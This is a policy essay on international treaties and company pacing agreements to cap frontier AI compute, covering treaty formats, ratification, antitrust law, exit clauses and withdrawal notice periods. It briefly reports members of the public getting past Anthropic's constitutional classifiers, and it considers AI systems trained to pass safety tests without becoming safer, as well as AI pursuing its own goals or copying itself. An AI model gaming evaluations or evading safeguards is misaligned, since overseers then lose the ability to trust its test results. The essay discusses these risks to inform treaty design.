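Even if the United States and China could verify a limit on frontier AI between themselves, other countries would remain free to exceed it. Including more countries closes that gap, but each has its own demands and may refuse to sign. Suppose each invited country had a 90% chance of accepting a given text, independently of the others. The chance that all of them would accept it is 81% for two countries, 35% for ten, and 12% for twenty. Real negotiators do better than this because they can rewrite the text or go ahead without a country that refuses, but they often win the extra signatures by asking less of everyone.

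The gap matters because non-parties could fill it with few chips. If they held 2% of the 20.2 million frontier AI chips that Epoch AI counted, they would have about 400,000. A company with a tenth of those could perform 10²⁶ operations in about a month if each chip were as fast as an H100. Better algorithms would also reduce the computing power needed. If efficiency triples every year, a country with 1/27 of the computing power it needs for a particular system will have enough after three years. An agreement that was safe with two parties at first would therefore need more of them later.

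A country that stayed out of an agreement could also affect those that joined. Its developers could publish an AI model for anyone to download, and companies from member countries could move staff there. In Gan's model, a follower six months behind catches up with a paused leader in about a year. The leader would have no right to inspect a follower that had never signed.

### Four ways to bring countries together

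The forecaster who expected negotiations to take about four years also compared four formats for an agreement.

| Format | How it would work | Attraction | Problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bilateral | The United States and China negotiate alone | Only two governments have to agree | China may reject a deal that leaves American allies free |
| Two-step | The United States and its allies agree informally, then negotiate with China | Covers the allies without a slow treaty among them | The allies may disagree with each other or with American concessions |
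| Double treaty | The United States and its allies conclude a treaty, then a second one with China | Shows China that the allies are serious | Slower, and more likely to offend Chinese leaders' sense of prestige |
| Led by other countries | Other countries write an agreement and invite the two powers to join | Can begin without either power | Nobody can compel them to join |

The forecaster thought the two-step format was about 50% likely to be the most tractable and the bilateral one about 30% likely, which leaves about 20% for the other two. These are one person's judgements, and the forecaster said that three more months of thought could move either of the first two figures by 15 percentage points. Their order would reverse if both moved that far toward each other.

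Whether an agreement between the United States and China should include American allies depends mostly on whether the United States and its allies act together. If they do, including the allies is easy, and China can no longer object that a country such as Britain might build what China had promised not to. If they don't, the United States has to finish a difficult negotiation with its allies before it can start another with China. The history of chip controls suggests they would act together only in part. The Netherlands and Japan restricted exports of chipmaking equipment to China in 2023, but only after months of American pressure, and their rules differed from the American ones.

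In 2026 the United States followed the bilateral format more closely, opening its AI dialogue with China without first settling a common position with its allies. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, supports the two-step format. He wants companies in democratic countries to coordinate before their governments approach authoritarian ones, but he also wants to keep advanced chips from China. The state-run Global Times described his plan as an attempt "to curb China's AI development", as quoted by Alberto in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. China may therefore be less willing to join if the allies agree among themselves first, particularly if they use the time to extend their lead.

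### One treaty, or a framework with protocols

Governments could write the limits into one detailed treaty, or start with a framework convention, which sets goals and general duties and leaves the details to later agreements called protocols. Countries that join the convention continue negotiating at a regular conference of the parties, and usually only they may join its protocols.

Villalobos and Maas, in *Beyond a Piecemeal Approach*, favour a framework convention on AI open to all countries. They worry that otherwise the United States and its allies will make one set of rules while China leads a rival group of countries that feel excluded. The vague text of a framework convention is easier for both sides to sign. It also lets governments postpone detailed rules until they know more about the technology, which is useful because a treaty written in haste could be very hard to amend.

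The drawback is delay, which Villalobos and Maas illustrate with the dates on which earlier agreements entered into force.

| Framework convention | Later agreement | Time between their entries into force |
|---|---|---|
| Climate change, 1994 | Kyoto Protocol, 2005 | 11 years |
| Climate change, 1994 | Paris Agreement, 2016 | 22 years |
| Biological diversity, 1993 | Cartagena Protocol, 2003 | 10 years |
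| Biological diversity, 1993 | Nagoya Protocol, 2014 | 21 years |
| Ozone layer, 1988 | Montreal Protocol, 1989 | Less than 4 months |

If efficiency tripled every year, a compute cap would become about 177,000 times looser over eleven years, so a wait like the one for Kyoto would defeat its purpose. The ozone case shows that starting with a framework and adding protocols later doesn't have to be slow. But governments often choose a framework because they cannot agree on anything firmer, and the same disagreement then delays the protocols.

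Villalobos and Maas propose a hybrid to reduce the delay. The convention would set detailed duties wherever states already agree, list protocols that the parties must negotiate, perhaps by set dates, and create a basic verification system that the conference could develop without a new protocol. The Basel Convention on hazardous waste is a precedent, since it regulated transport in detail and left liability for later.

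The hybrid is a sensible design for subjects such as incident reports and testing standards. It helps less with limits on frontier AI. Villalobos and Maas see growing support for strict prohibitions and suggest banning, for example, highly advanced systems that could plan far ahead or might be misaligned. But the United Nations resolutions they cite commit members to AI that is "safe, secure, and trustworthy", which is far from an agreement on what to prohibit. If a cap needs only two governments to work, those two could agree on it themselves and use a framework convention to bring in everyone else.

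### Approval at home

For the United States to ratify a treaty, 67 senators must vote for it if all 100 are present. Neither party has held that many seats since the 1960s, so a treaty on AI would need support from both. President Obama got 71 votes for New START in 2010, but in 1999 the Senate rejected the treaty banning all nuclear tests by 51 votes to 48. Even if the Senate approves a framework convention, the convention's protocols may not get through. The Senate approved the climate convention in 1992, but no president submitted its Kyoto Protocol for a vote.

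An executive agreement approved by Congress needs simple majorities in both houses, though senators usually need 60 votes to end debate. Congress approved the 1972 interim arms control agreement on American and Soviet missiles this way. A president could also act alone, as Obama did when the United States joined the Paris climate agreement. Trump then withdrew from it, which showed other governments how much such a promise depends on the next election. A Senate vote offers only limited protection against withdrawal, since presidents have also left ratified treaties on missile defence and intermediate-range missiles without asking the Senate.

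Congress would probably have to act on a compute cap, whatever form the agreement took. The agreement would bind the American government, which would then need a law to bind the companies. A president might therefore save little time by avoiding a Senate vote, unless existing powers over exports and national security cover domestic training runs. China's leaders would face less opposition at home, but they would have reason not to close any Chinese project until Congress passed the law.

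### What drew countries into the Montreal Protocol

The 1987 Montreal Protocol limited chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, including the chlorofluorocarbons then common in refrigerators and spray cans. Every member of the United Nations has joined it. Parties had to stop importing the chemicals from non-parties in 1990 and stop exporting to them in 1993. Developing countries got ten extra years to meet most of the limits, and in 1990 the parties agreed to create a fund to pay their added cost of switching to substitutes. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992.

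Trade measures against countries outside an agreement become stronger as more countries join. Suppose a country gains 2 by staying out, but loses trade worth 5 times the share of the world market that has joined. If a quarter of the market has joined, the country loses 1.25 and stays out. Once the share passes 40%, it loses more than 2 and does better to join, which raises the pressure on the rest. The first members must therefore be large enough, or offer others enough money to join, to reach that point.

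Restricting the supply of chips could put more pressure on countries to join than restricting trade in refrigerants, because so few companies make the most advanced chips and the machines that print them. If the United States, its allies and China all refused to supply non-parties, no other country could soon build a large stock of these chips. But the parties would want to attract members without giving each of them the means to break the rules. They could offer computing time in monitored data centres instead of chips, or share valuable AI applications. Villalobos and Maas suggest making such benefits, and access to markets, conditional on compliance, much as the nuclear non-proliferation system promises civilian nuclear technology to states that give up nuclear weapons.

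Threatening to withhold advanced chips would work poorly against China itself, because the United States has already carried out most of that threat by restricting China's access to them. Relaxing the restrictions could still be a reward for joining, if American officials were confident that inspectors could account for every chip. Ozone diplomacy was also easier because chemical companies could sell substitutes for the banned products, whereas nobody can offer a substitute for superintelligence to a government that expects it to bring lasting military dominance.

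Taiwan makes most of the world's leading AI chips, but it is not a member of the United Nations, and China would object to its signing as a state. The Montreal Protocol let parties trade with a non-party that they judged to be complying fully with its rules. A similar clause could bring Taiwan's factories under the rules of an AI agreement without settling whether Taiwan is a state.

### What companies may agree among themselves

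AI companies could coordinate before governments do, and a few of them build most frontier AI systems. Felstead (2025) recounts in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* that in 2019 Amanda Askell and colleagues described racing at the expense of safety as a collective action problem. This problem resembles the prisoner's dilemma between states, but companies also face competition law, which exists partly to stop rivals from agreeing to hold back.

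In the United States, Section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits agreements "in restraint of trade". Courts weigh the benefits and harms of most agreements under the "rule of reason". They treat a few kinds as illegal per se, meaning companies cannot defend them by pointing to good effects. These usually include agreements between competitors to fix prices, divide markets or restrict output. An agreement between AI companies to pause development looks like a restriction on output.

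Felstead, a competition lawyer at the Center for Law & AI Risk, considers a proposal by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett for coordinated pausing. Developers would test their models for dangerous capabilities. If a model failed, its developer would pause work on it and notify the others, who would pause work on similar models until they had investigated the danger and put safeguards in place. The legal risk depends on who makes commitments and what they commit to do.

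| What the companies do | Legal risk in the United States |
|---|---|
| Test each other's models or report incidents to each other | Low, if they keep prices, release dates and similar plans out of it |
| Pause by individual decision, under public pressure | Low, because there is no agreement |
| Each contract with the same auditor, who can trigger a pause for all | Uncertain, because one company's failed test restricts the others |
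| Sign a contract to pause together | High, possibly illegal per se |
| Agree on minimum prices to pay for safety work | Illegal per se |
| Pause because a law requires it | None |

An agreement between AI companies may violate antitrust law even if its purpose is good. An association of engineers defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would endanger public safety. The US Supreme Court rejected this argument in 1978 as a "frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". In *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, Felstead (2026) thinks a court might be more sympathetic to a monitored pause, because the people AI endangers are mostly not its customers. But he points out that the features that make a pause credible, such as firm commitments, verification and penalties, are also the evidence a plaintiff would need. Customers and competitors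 can sue for three times their losses, and state attorneys general can sue even if federal officials approve of the pause.

Existing antitrust exemptions only partly help. Under a 1993 law on cooperative research, courts judge contracts for joint research by the rule of reason, and companies that notify the government can limit the damages they might owe. The law probably covers shared safety tests, but it excludes agreements that restrict the marketing or distribution of products. Felstead therefore recommends a narrow exception for pauses that respond to a specific danger, last for a limited time and remain open to review. He also supports a draft law that would protect exchanges of information about frontier risks, modelled on a 2015 exemption for sharing information about cybersecurity threats.

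Officials can act sooner than Congress. Companies can ask the Department of Justice in advance how it would respond to a planned collaboration. In 2024 the department and the Federal Trade Commission withdrew their general guidelines on cooperation between competitors, and in 2026 they opened a joint inquiry into new ones. Guidance would reassure companies about federal enforcement, but it would not stop private lawsuits.

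The law allows a good deal of cooperation in the meantime. In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's released models for safety problems. *AI Pacing Agreements*, guidance from the American law firm Holland & Knight, contrasts a promise to slow down collectively with an agreement to invest jointly in safety research while each company sets its own timetable. Joint investment is much safer legally, but it doesn't commit companies to slowing down, which is the restraint that matters most. A law passed by Congress to carry out an international cap would remove the legal problem, since companies that obey a legal limit are not conspiring with each other.

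The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* objects that coordinated pacing would favor established companies, which can afford compliance when new ones can't. The objection has force, because a limit on training would also protect today's leaders from challengers. It is stronger against a private agreement than against a public rule, which legislators can combine with conditions on prices, access or the licensing of new entrants. Felstead himself opposes any general exemption for AI companies.

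### From the July letter to the November proposals

In June 2026 Anthropic's research institute published an essay on AI that can design its own successors. According to Felstead, the essay said that Anthropic expected to slow down or pause if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same. The pause would have to include well-resourced developers in several countries. Someone would also have to specify what starts it, what ends it and who decides.

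In July, more than 1,100 employees of frontier AI companies, including Amodei, signed a statement asking the US government to support an international effort to pace AI development deliberately, as The AI Daily Brief's *The AI Industry Asks Government to Slow It Down* (2026) reported. Critics replied that the industry was asking the government to stop work that the companies could stop on their own. Any one company could stop, but doing so alone would mainly change who leads.

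Amodei set out a plan on 12 September in an essay called "We Must Pace the Frontier". It has three steps:

- outside evaluators with lasting, employee-like access check each company's training, safety practices and incidents
- companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress
- democratic governments seek agreement with authoritarian ones, with verification

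Anthropic committed itself to the evaluators without waiting for others or needing anyone's permission. Amodei compared the arrangement to the government supervisors who work inside large banks. For the agreement between companies, he suggested checkpoints at which a model that had reached a certain ability would have to pass certain safety tests before its developer went further. Companies might also limit the compute they use or how much they use AI to improve AI. In a footnote that Holland & Knight quotes, he acknowledged that some of this would require "government mediation or waivers of antitrust restrictions".

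Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, agreed that frontier AI development needed pacing and promised to admit evaluators on the same terms. Elon Musk of xAI wrote "Dario is right". Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes that neither reply endorsed the whole plan. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that Musk later said research was unlikely to slow, though companies could withhold new capabilities from the public, which would limit only deployment.

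On 29 September Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House. It covers internal controls and outside auditors, but it doesn't limit training, and nobody can enforce it in court. The companies made their promise to the American government, so the accord gives China no right to check anything.

The follow-through has been mixed. On 30 November Amodei published a second essay and announced that Anthropic had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. Evaluators have entered the companies, but thezvi reports in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that they don't get everything employees get, partly because the companies want to protect their intellectual property. Anthropic has also hired the consulting firm Accenture as an evaluator for $1 billion over five years, according to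 The American Conservative. An evaluator with that much money at stake may hesitate to report bad news about its client, and a foreign government would suspect it of holding back.

The second essay moved from company promises towards law. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* lists Amodei's proposals, which include compulsory risk assessments, independent tests that would let the government block unsafe models, and safety thresholds that companies must meet before going further. He also suggested a possible 60-to-90-day wait before a company may use a powerful new model to develop its successor.

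The effect of that wait would depend on how fast companies develop new generations. If a generation takes six months, adding 60 to 90 days would cut the pace by a quarter to a third. If AI shortened the work to a few days, the wait would hold companies to four to six generations a year. It would therefore limit runaway acceleration more than it would slow today's progress. Andrew Yoon of CivAI, a safety nonprofit, called the proposed waiting periods "too fast" and said nothing in the plan would stop progress from accelerating dramatically. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar instead want a permanent ban on superintelligence and a temporary pause in advanced development until federal rules are in place. Amodei considers stopping infeasible and undesirable.

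### Whether company promises prepare for a treaty or replace it

Companies' early safety commitments can serve as drafts for later rules. Karnofsky (2024), in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, compared them to the first version of a product, which its makers release early and improve as they find faults. Research alone might take decades to produce mature standards, but companies that try out imperfect ones sooner can show policymakers which of them work. An inspectorate would also benefit from evaluators who had already learned how to examine a training run without exposing a company's secrets.

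Companies that accept limits at home may also start to want them abroad. In 1986 an association of American producers and users of chlorofluorocarbons endorsed international limits, partly because it feared that the United States would otherwise regulate its industry unilaterally. AI companies under strict American rules would have a similar reason to press for a treaty that covered their Chinese competitors.

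The opposing argument is that weak rules take the place of strong ones. Brennan, Kak and Myers West (2025), in *The Storm Clouds Looming Past the State Moratorium*, give the example of facial recognition. Many campaigners wanted to ban police from using it. With Microsoft's support, Washington State instead passed a law that provided for optional audits and consultation. Brennan and colleagues warned that the AI industry would seek a federal law that imposed modest disclosure duties and stopped states from going further.

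In a post of 30 November 2026, Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research institute, wrote that Anthropic had used its influence to support only one federal bill. Common Dreams describes this bill as an industry draft that would have overridden some state laws and let the government block dangerous models only when catastrophic harm was imminent. The November essay by Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, takes nearly the opposite position and would leave states free to adopt stricter rules. Bullock thinks people should judge the company by what it lobbies for. That standard is reasonable now that the essay lists measures for the company to support.

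Both arguments describe things that have happened, so the answer probably depends on the promise. Embedded evaluators produce trained people and tested procedures, which a treaty could use if governments took over choosing and paying the evaluators. An accord without enforcement produces much less and lets officials claim they have already dealt with the problem. Promises that come with a ban on stricter laws are the worst preparation for a treaty, because a government that has given up the power to block a model at home cannot promise another country that it will limit the model's training.

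## How long an agreement would last and how it could end

A government willing to accept foreign inspectors and pass laws to bind its AI companies might still hesitate to join an agreement if it did not know when the limits would end. Most people who propose limits on frontier AI want to lift them eventually, because a permanent halt would give up any benefits advanced AI could bring. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, finds that researchers have paid little attention to how the limits would end, and that some people see the lack of consensus on this as a barrier to any agreement.

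An agreement expires when the period fixed in its text runs out. A party withdraws when it chooses to leave. Withdrawal ends a treaty between two countries, but a larger treaty normally stays in force for the others. A relaxation condition loosens limits, such as a compute cap, once the parties have met it. A termination condition ends the agreement. Finke counts termination as an extreme form of relaxation, because a very high cap no longer restricts anyone.

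### When the text has no exit clause

The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties provides default rules for what negotiators leave out. Under Article 54, the parties can end a treaty at any time if they all consent. If a treaty has no exit clause, Article 56 allows a party to withdraw on its own only if the parties meant to allow this or the nature of the treaty implies it, and the party must give 12 months' notice.

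The legal scholar Laurence Helfer writes in *Terminating Treaties* that Humphrey Waldock, who helped draft the rules on leaving treaties, thought disarmament treaties without an exit clause should continue indefinitely. Waldock's colleagues were divided, and the compromise did not define which treaties imply a right to leave. A compute cap resembles disarmament, so a government that agreed to a cap without an exit clause might have no lawful way to withdraw unilaterally.

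In 1997 North Korea tried to leave the main UN treaty on civil and political rights, which has no exit clause. The UN Secretary-General said it could leave only if every other party agreed, and Denmark did not. North Korea appears to have accepted this, and in 2000 it submitted its overdue report under the treaty. But a compute cap would work only if states complied with it, and barring an unwilling state from leaving would not make it comply.

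A party can respond to a violation without withdrawing. Under Article 60 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a material breach of a two-country treaty entitles the other party to suspend or end it. In a larger treaty, any other party may suspend its own obligations if the breach radically changes every party's position, as a secret training run far above the cap probably would. Article 62 allows a party to end or leave a treaty after a fundamental change of circumstances, but only if the parties did not foresee the change.

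Governments would be unwise to rely on these rules for AI. The United States has never ratified the convention, and Helfer considers it an open question whether the exit rules have become customary law, which would bind the United States even without ratification.

Many treaties therefore have exit clauses of their own. Koremenos and Nau (2010), in *Exit, No Exit*, studied a random sample of 142 agreements. According to Helfer, 60% of these had such a clause, though more than half of the security agreements did not. *How withdrawal provisions affect multilateral environmental agreement* (2020) gives two reasons from earlier research why exit clauses may encourage states to join. They insure a state against changes in its situation, and a long notice period stops other states from leaving suddenly to take advantage of those that stay. A longer notice period protects better against sudden exits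 but insures a state less well against changes in its own situation.

### How earlier treaties ended

Finke surveyed earlier treaties on weapons and the environment and found none that sets criteria for ending once it has achieved its purpose. Their exit rules mainly cover a state that wants to leave before then.

| Treaty | Duration | Notice required | Who has given notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Washington Naval Treaty, 1922 | Until the end of 1936 or later | Two years, ending the treaty for everyone | Japan |
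| Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), 1968 | 25 years, made indefinite in 1995 | Three months | North Korea |
| Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, 1972 | Unlimited | Six months | United States |
| Biological Weapons Convention, 1972 | Unlimited | Three months | Nobody |
| START, 1991 | 15 years, with five-year extensions | Six months | Nobody |
| New START, 2010 | Ten years, with one extension of up to five | Three months | Nobody, though Russia suspended its participation |
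| Paris Agreement, 2015 | No end date | One year, after the first three years | United States, twice |

(Finke gives six months for the NPT, but its Article X requires three.)

Perhaps these treaties have no criteria for success because their purposes have no natural end. Nobody expects a day when it will be safe for every country to have nuclear weapons. An agreement to limit AI would be unusual because many of its supporters hope to make it unnecessary.

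The ABM Treaty, which limited missile defences, allowed either side to leave if it decided that "extraordinary events" had jeopardised its supreme interests. President Bush gave notice in December 2001, arguing that the treaty prevented the United States from defending itself against missiles from terrorists and "rogue" states. Because the United States made this judgement itself, the condition restrained it very little. The day after the withdrawal took effect, Russia abandoned START II, another agreement on nuclear missiles. A withdrawal can therefore lead the remaining party to stop cooperating on other subjects too.

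North Korea gave notice under a similar clause in the NPT in March 1993 and suspended it in June, one day before it would have taken effect. In January 2003 it announced it was leaving and claimed it had only one day of notice left. Many parties still do not recognise the withdrawal, but North Korea tested a nuclear weapon in 2006. An AI agreement could at least require a party that suspends its notice to start the whole period again if it later decides to leave.

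New START expired without either country withdrawing. The United States and Russia extended it in early 2021, days before its initial ten-year term ended, and the text allowed no second extension. Russia suspended its participation in 2023, and the treaty lapsed in February 2026 with no successor ready. A short term had made sense when the two governments could expect to negotiate a better treaty before it expired, but by 2026 they were hardly negotiating.

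Finke dates Japan's notice to end the Washington Naval Treaty to the end of a 24-year period, but the treaty lasted less than 15 years. It was to stay in force until at least 31 December 1936, and any power could end it then by giving two years' notice. Japan no longer accepted a smaller fleet than the American and British ones and gave notice in the last days of 1934, and Time reported that week that the treaty would lapse two years later. The date matters because Finke cites the treaty's relative success as a reason to leave a withdrawal clause out of an AI agreement if no outsider could catch up. The powers did stay in the treaty for its first term, but it ended as soon as its text allowed.

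### Grading the conditions for raising a cap

Finke assumes that the members of NATO and China have agreed on a compute cap, while some country outside the agreement has a much smaller but real ability to develop frontier AI. In this scenario, no party can switch off another's chips, so a party that cheats risks little beyond damage to its reputation. The United States is about seven months ahead of China. Governments take the danger from AI as seriously as they took nuclear war in the 1960s, but they also expect large economic benefits from it.

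On these assumptions, Finke judges possible conditions by four criteria:

- accuracy, or how well the condition tracks whether the risks are under control, even when companies have money riding on the answer
- sovereignty, or how much freedom each party keeps to change its mind
- verifiability, or how easily the parties can agree that somebody has met the condition
- precedent, or how well similar conditions have worked in earlier treaties

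The criteria are in Finke's order of importance. Finke grades the conditions on each criterion but does not combine the grades. The table sorts the conditions by accuracy first and uses the other criteria to break ties.

| Condition | Accuracy | Sovereignty | Verifiability | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enough progress in safety and preparedness | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
| No AI-related incidents | Medium | Medium | High | Low |
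| No relaxation condition at all | Medium | Low | High | Medium |
| Creation of a global AI project | Medium | Low | High | Low |
| Withdrawal after extraordinary events | Low | High | Low | Medium |
| Fixed time limit | Low | Medium | High | High |
| Conditions that a new body specifies later | Not graded | High | Not graded | Medium |

Some of the grades are debatable. A year without incidents would show that people could handle the systems the cap allowed, which is weak evidence that they could handle stronger ones, as Finke acknowledges. Someone who wanted to keep the limits could also deliberately cause an incident. One database lists 370 AI incidents in 2025, 211 of them attributed to malicious actors, so the parties would first have to decide which incidents counted.

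A global project would let countries develop AI together and spend more of their effort on safety. But it would require unprecedented cooperation, and it would not provide a way to decide when to go further. If the agreement required a particular country to take part, that country could keep the cap in place indefinitely by refusing to join.

### Why preparedness is hard to specify

Preparedness includes alignment research and society's ability to cope with cyberattacks or sudden unemployment. A condition based on it is accurate almost by definition, because it depends directly on whether the world is ready for stronger AI. It is difficult, however, to turn this into a test that American and Chinese officials would score the same way.

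The parties could appoint a council of experts to estimate the chance of human extinction over, say, the next 25 years with and without the agreement. They would keep the limits as long as the council found that these made extinction much less likely. But governments would in effect be handing the council a decision about national security. Nobody could check its estimates in time, and it might weigh unemployment against rarer catastrophes differently from the governments it advised.

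They could instead ask the council to judge solutions to a list of technical problems, much as mathematicians judge solutions to famous unsolved ones. A demanding version would require developers to extract the algorithms inside an AI system and give a proof, which anyone could check, that these meet a safety requirement. Many developers regard provably safe AI as out of reach, so this condition might amount to a permanent ban.

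Tests are more practical, but it is easy to trust them too much. In 2025 Anthropic tested constitutional classifiers, filters meant to stop a model from giving dangerous help. Testers spent about 3,000 hours trying to find a way around them that worked on all ten test questions, and failed. When the company opened a challenge to the public, several people got past the filters on every question within five days. If the first result had satisfied a relaxation condition, governments would have raised the cap because of a defence that could be broken.

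Such a test would also cover only misuse. To guard against a system that pursued its own goals, a treaty might require researchers to explain the system's outputs by listing every concept it uses internally. Many researchers are working towards this, but they have not agreed how to tell when such a list is complete. Finke concludes that none of these conditions would be enough on its own.

A precise test is easier to verify, but companies would also know what their systems must do to pass it. A company that would earn billions from a higher cap might train its systems to pass without making them much safer. The parties could keep some test questions secret or change them every year, but each party would then want to know who had written them.

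Some defenders of MIRI's draft regard any detailed exit plan written today as guesswork. They would let the agreement's governing body judge evidence of safety once someone produces it. Supporters of Plan A doubt that a halt would last that long and say that halts often broke down in war games.

### Five years to agree on an ending

Finke's proposal applies the cap from the first day but postpones the difficult work of setting the conditions for relaxing it. A new organisation spends up to five years working out these conditions, which have to address rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and catastrophic changes in society. If the parties accept the conditions, the cap rises in stages as the parties meet them. If they cannot agree by the end of the fifth year, they can extend the agreement for two more years or let it end.

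The model is the ozone convention, whose parties first committed to research and adopted binding limits two years later. AI develops too quickly for that order, so Finke would set the limits first. The organisation could also observe how safety research progresses under a cap before proposing when to raise it.

Because the parties have to approve the conditions, the organisation cannot impose rules that most of them consider reckless or impossibly strict. But the agreement ends if the parties do nothing, which gives the most power to the government that most wants to race. It can reject every proposal and wait. If the cap continued until everyone agreed to change it, the most cautious government would have the same power to keep it. Finke suggests that a chosen subset of parties could decide, which would prevent a small country from blocking the rest. This would not help if the United States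 and China disagreed, since neither would accept being outvoted by the other's allies.

A known end date also encourages stockpiling. If AI chips kept doubling in number every six months, the parties would have about 1,000 times as many after five years (2¹⁰ = 1,024). Finke recognises that developers might use the time to prepare and suggests that the limits might have to cover such preparation, as MIRI's limits on chip production would. The parties would also have to keep lowering the cap as algorithms improved, just to hold capabilities steady while they discussed whether to raise them.

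Finke gives no particular reason for choosing five years. That is long given how fast AI develops, but short compared with the decades that MIRI's team thinks safety could take. The single two-year extension has the same weakness as New START's, because the parties cannot extend again if relations are bad when it runs out. Repeated two-year extensions might work better, since a reluctant government would have to make only a small commitment each time.

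### Where the four months come from

Under Finke's proposal, a party can also withdraw after extraordinary events by giving four months' notice. Finke has in mind a non-party that gets enough chips for a training run at the cap and starts to build a data centre for them. The parties should be free to respond before the non-party can overtake them. According to the Epoch AI data that Finke uses, the fastest plan for a gigawatt data centre takes 12 months, but developers completed the fastest frontier data centre so far in about four months. Finke uses the shorter time as the notice period.

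If a party gives notice of withdrawal on the day an outsider begins construction, the party can start a larger training run when its notice period ends, and the outsider can start one when its building is ready.

| Notice period | If the outsider builds in 4 months, the party can start | If it builds in 12 months, the party can start |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1 month before it | 9 months before it |
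| 4 months | At the same time | 8 months before it |
| 6 months | 2 months after it | 6 months before it |
| 12 months | 8 months after it | At the same time |

If the party takes two months to notice the construction, it can always start two months later. It would still have larger data centres and more experienced researchers than the outsider, so a short delay might not matter.

A notice period of four months is at the 28th percentile among 86 of the agreements Koremenos and Nau studied, so it is fairly short but not extreme. (These 86 are presumably the agreements with exit clauses, since 86 is about 60% of 142.) Helfer says the most common notice periods are 12 and six months.

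The calculation covers only what the departing party needs. If the United States gave notice because of a small outsider, China would have four months to prepare for an American programme much more dangerous to it than the outsider's. The United States would still have to obey the cap and admit inspectors until then, but it could buy chips and plan its next training run. China's response window would already have been shrinking as chips accumulated.

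MIRI's draft, by Scher and colleagues, gives far more weight to protecting the parties that stay. The agreement would have unlimited duration, and a state could leave with 12 months' notice, during which the others would certify that it will be unable to build dangerous AI. For a small country, this might mean giving up a few thousand chips. The United States and China, the parties that matter most, would be very unlikely to hand over their chips in order to leave, so for them the rule would probably work only as a warning.

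An agreement could also have two notice periods. A party might be allowed to leave with four months' notice if inspectors confirmed that a non-party was building the means to exceed the cap, and with 12 months' notice for any other reason. This would protect the parties from outsiders without making it as easy for them to surprise each other as a single short notice period would.

### An outsider reaches the cap in year two

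Suppose a non-party begins building in month 14 of the agreement and finishes in month 18. American intelligence detects this in month 16, and the United States gives notice at once. It can exceed the cap from month 20, two months after the non-party could have started its first run.

An outsider that reaches the cap can do no more than the parties are allowed to do. The danger comes if it goes further, which would take more chips and more time. The United States could therefore wait and press the outsider to join, perhaps by offering computing time or threatening its chip supply. But the withdrawal clause lets each party judge its own situation, so the most nervous government decides when to stop waiting. Once the United States had left, China would have little reason to stay. A third country with one large data centre could thus cause the agreement to collapse even while both the United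 States and China were complying with it.

Raising the cap together would do less damage. In year two, however, the new organisation would probably still be working on its conditions for relaxing the cap, and those would concern safety, not competition from outside. The parties could amend the agreement, but they would be negotiating under pressure while the outsider trained its system.

Treaty law offers little help to a state that wants to leave sooner than the withdrawal clause allows. Finke suggests that an outsider's realistic chance of overtaking the parties could count as a fundamental change of circumstances under Article 62 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties. But the article covers only changes the parties did not foresee, and negotiators who wrote a withdrawal clause for this case could hardly claim that they had not foreseen it. Even if the article applied, a state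 invoking it would normally have to wait at least three months for objections, almost as long as Finke's notice period.

The scheme would be more durable if it allowed temporary matching. If inspectors confirmed that a non-party had exceeded the cap, the parties could raise their own cap to the same level for six months and renew the increase only by agreement. Each would keep its inspectors in the other's data centres. The parties would be less safe than if the non-party had joined, but safer than if they had all left the agreement.

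### Limits that should never end

Some people object to relaxation conditions altogether. The physicist Anthony Aguirre, whom Finke cites, argues that people should never develop certain levels of AI. On this view, parties that schedule increases in the cap accept in advance what the agreement ought to prevent, and give companies a reason to keep lobbying.

Even if an agreement had no provision for ending it, all the parties could still end it together under Article 54, so it would last until the most cautious party agreed to end it. A government that expected great benefits from safe AI would be reluctant to give other parties that veto, and might cheat if it came to believe that the danger had passed.

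A permanent ban makes more sense for particular capabilities than for compute. The Biological Weapons Convention has no end date because its parties never expect to want the weapons it forbids. A ban on AI that copies itself across the internet without permission could also be permanent, whereas a compute limit of 10²⁴ operations would also block useful systems that later research might make safe. Finke notes that restrictions on capabilities might not need conditions for relaxing them if they captured the risks accurately, but that depends on tests nobody has developed yet.

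### Agreeing now or later

A lasting agreement could also preserve mistakes made when it was written. The UN Charter, one of Finke's examples of a treaty without a termination clause, still gives a veto to the five powers that obtained it in 1945. If an AI council gave vetoes to the United States and China, the two countries might keep them long after the reasons for granting them had gone.

In Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026), Fin Moorhouse takes this worry seriously but argues that some agreements are possible only while nobody knows who will win. His main example is a deal between the United States and China to share future resources. Each has 10 units today and an even chance of winning the AI race. Without a deal, the winner will have 10,000 units and the loser 1. If each country values every tenfold gain equally, this gamble is worth the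 same to it as a guaranteed √(10,000 × 1) = 100 units, which is much less than the 5,000 it would get from an even split.

An even split becomes less attractive to a side as it grows more confident of winning. A side with probability p of winning values the gamble at 10,000ᵖ units, which exceeds the 5,000 units from an even split once p passes about 92%. Above that point it would refuse the split, although its rival would want one more than ever.

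Like an agreement to divide resources, a compute cap requires the leader to give up a chance of winning. If the American lead grew from seven months to several years, the United States might lose interest in equal limits. The case for reaching an agreement quickly is weaker if both governments come to believe that nobody could control superintelligence, because even the winner would then gain nothing.

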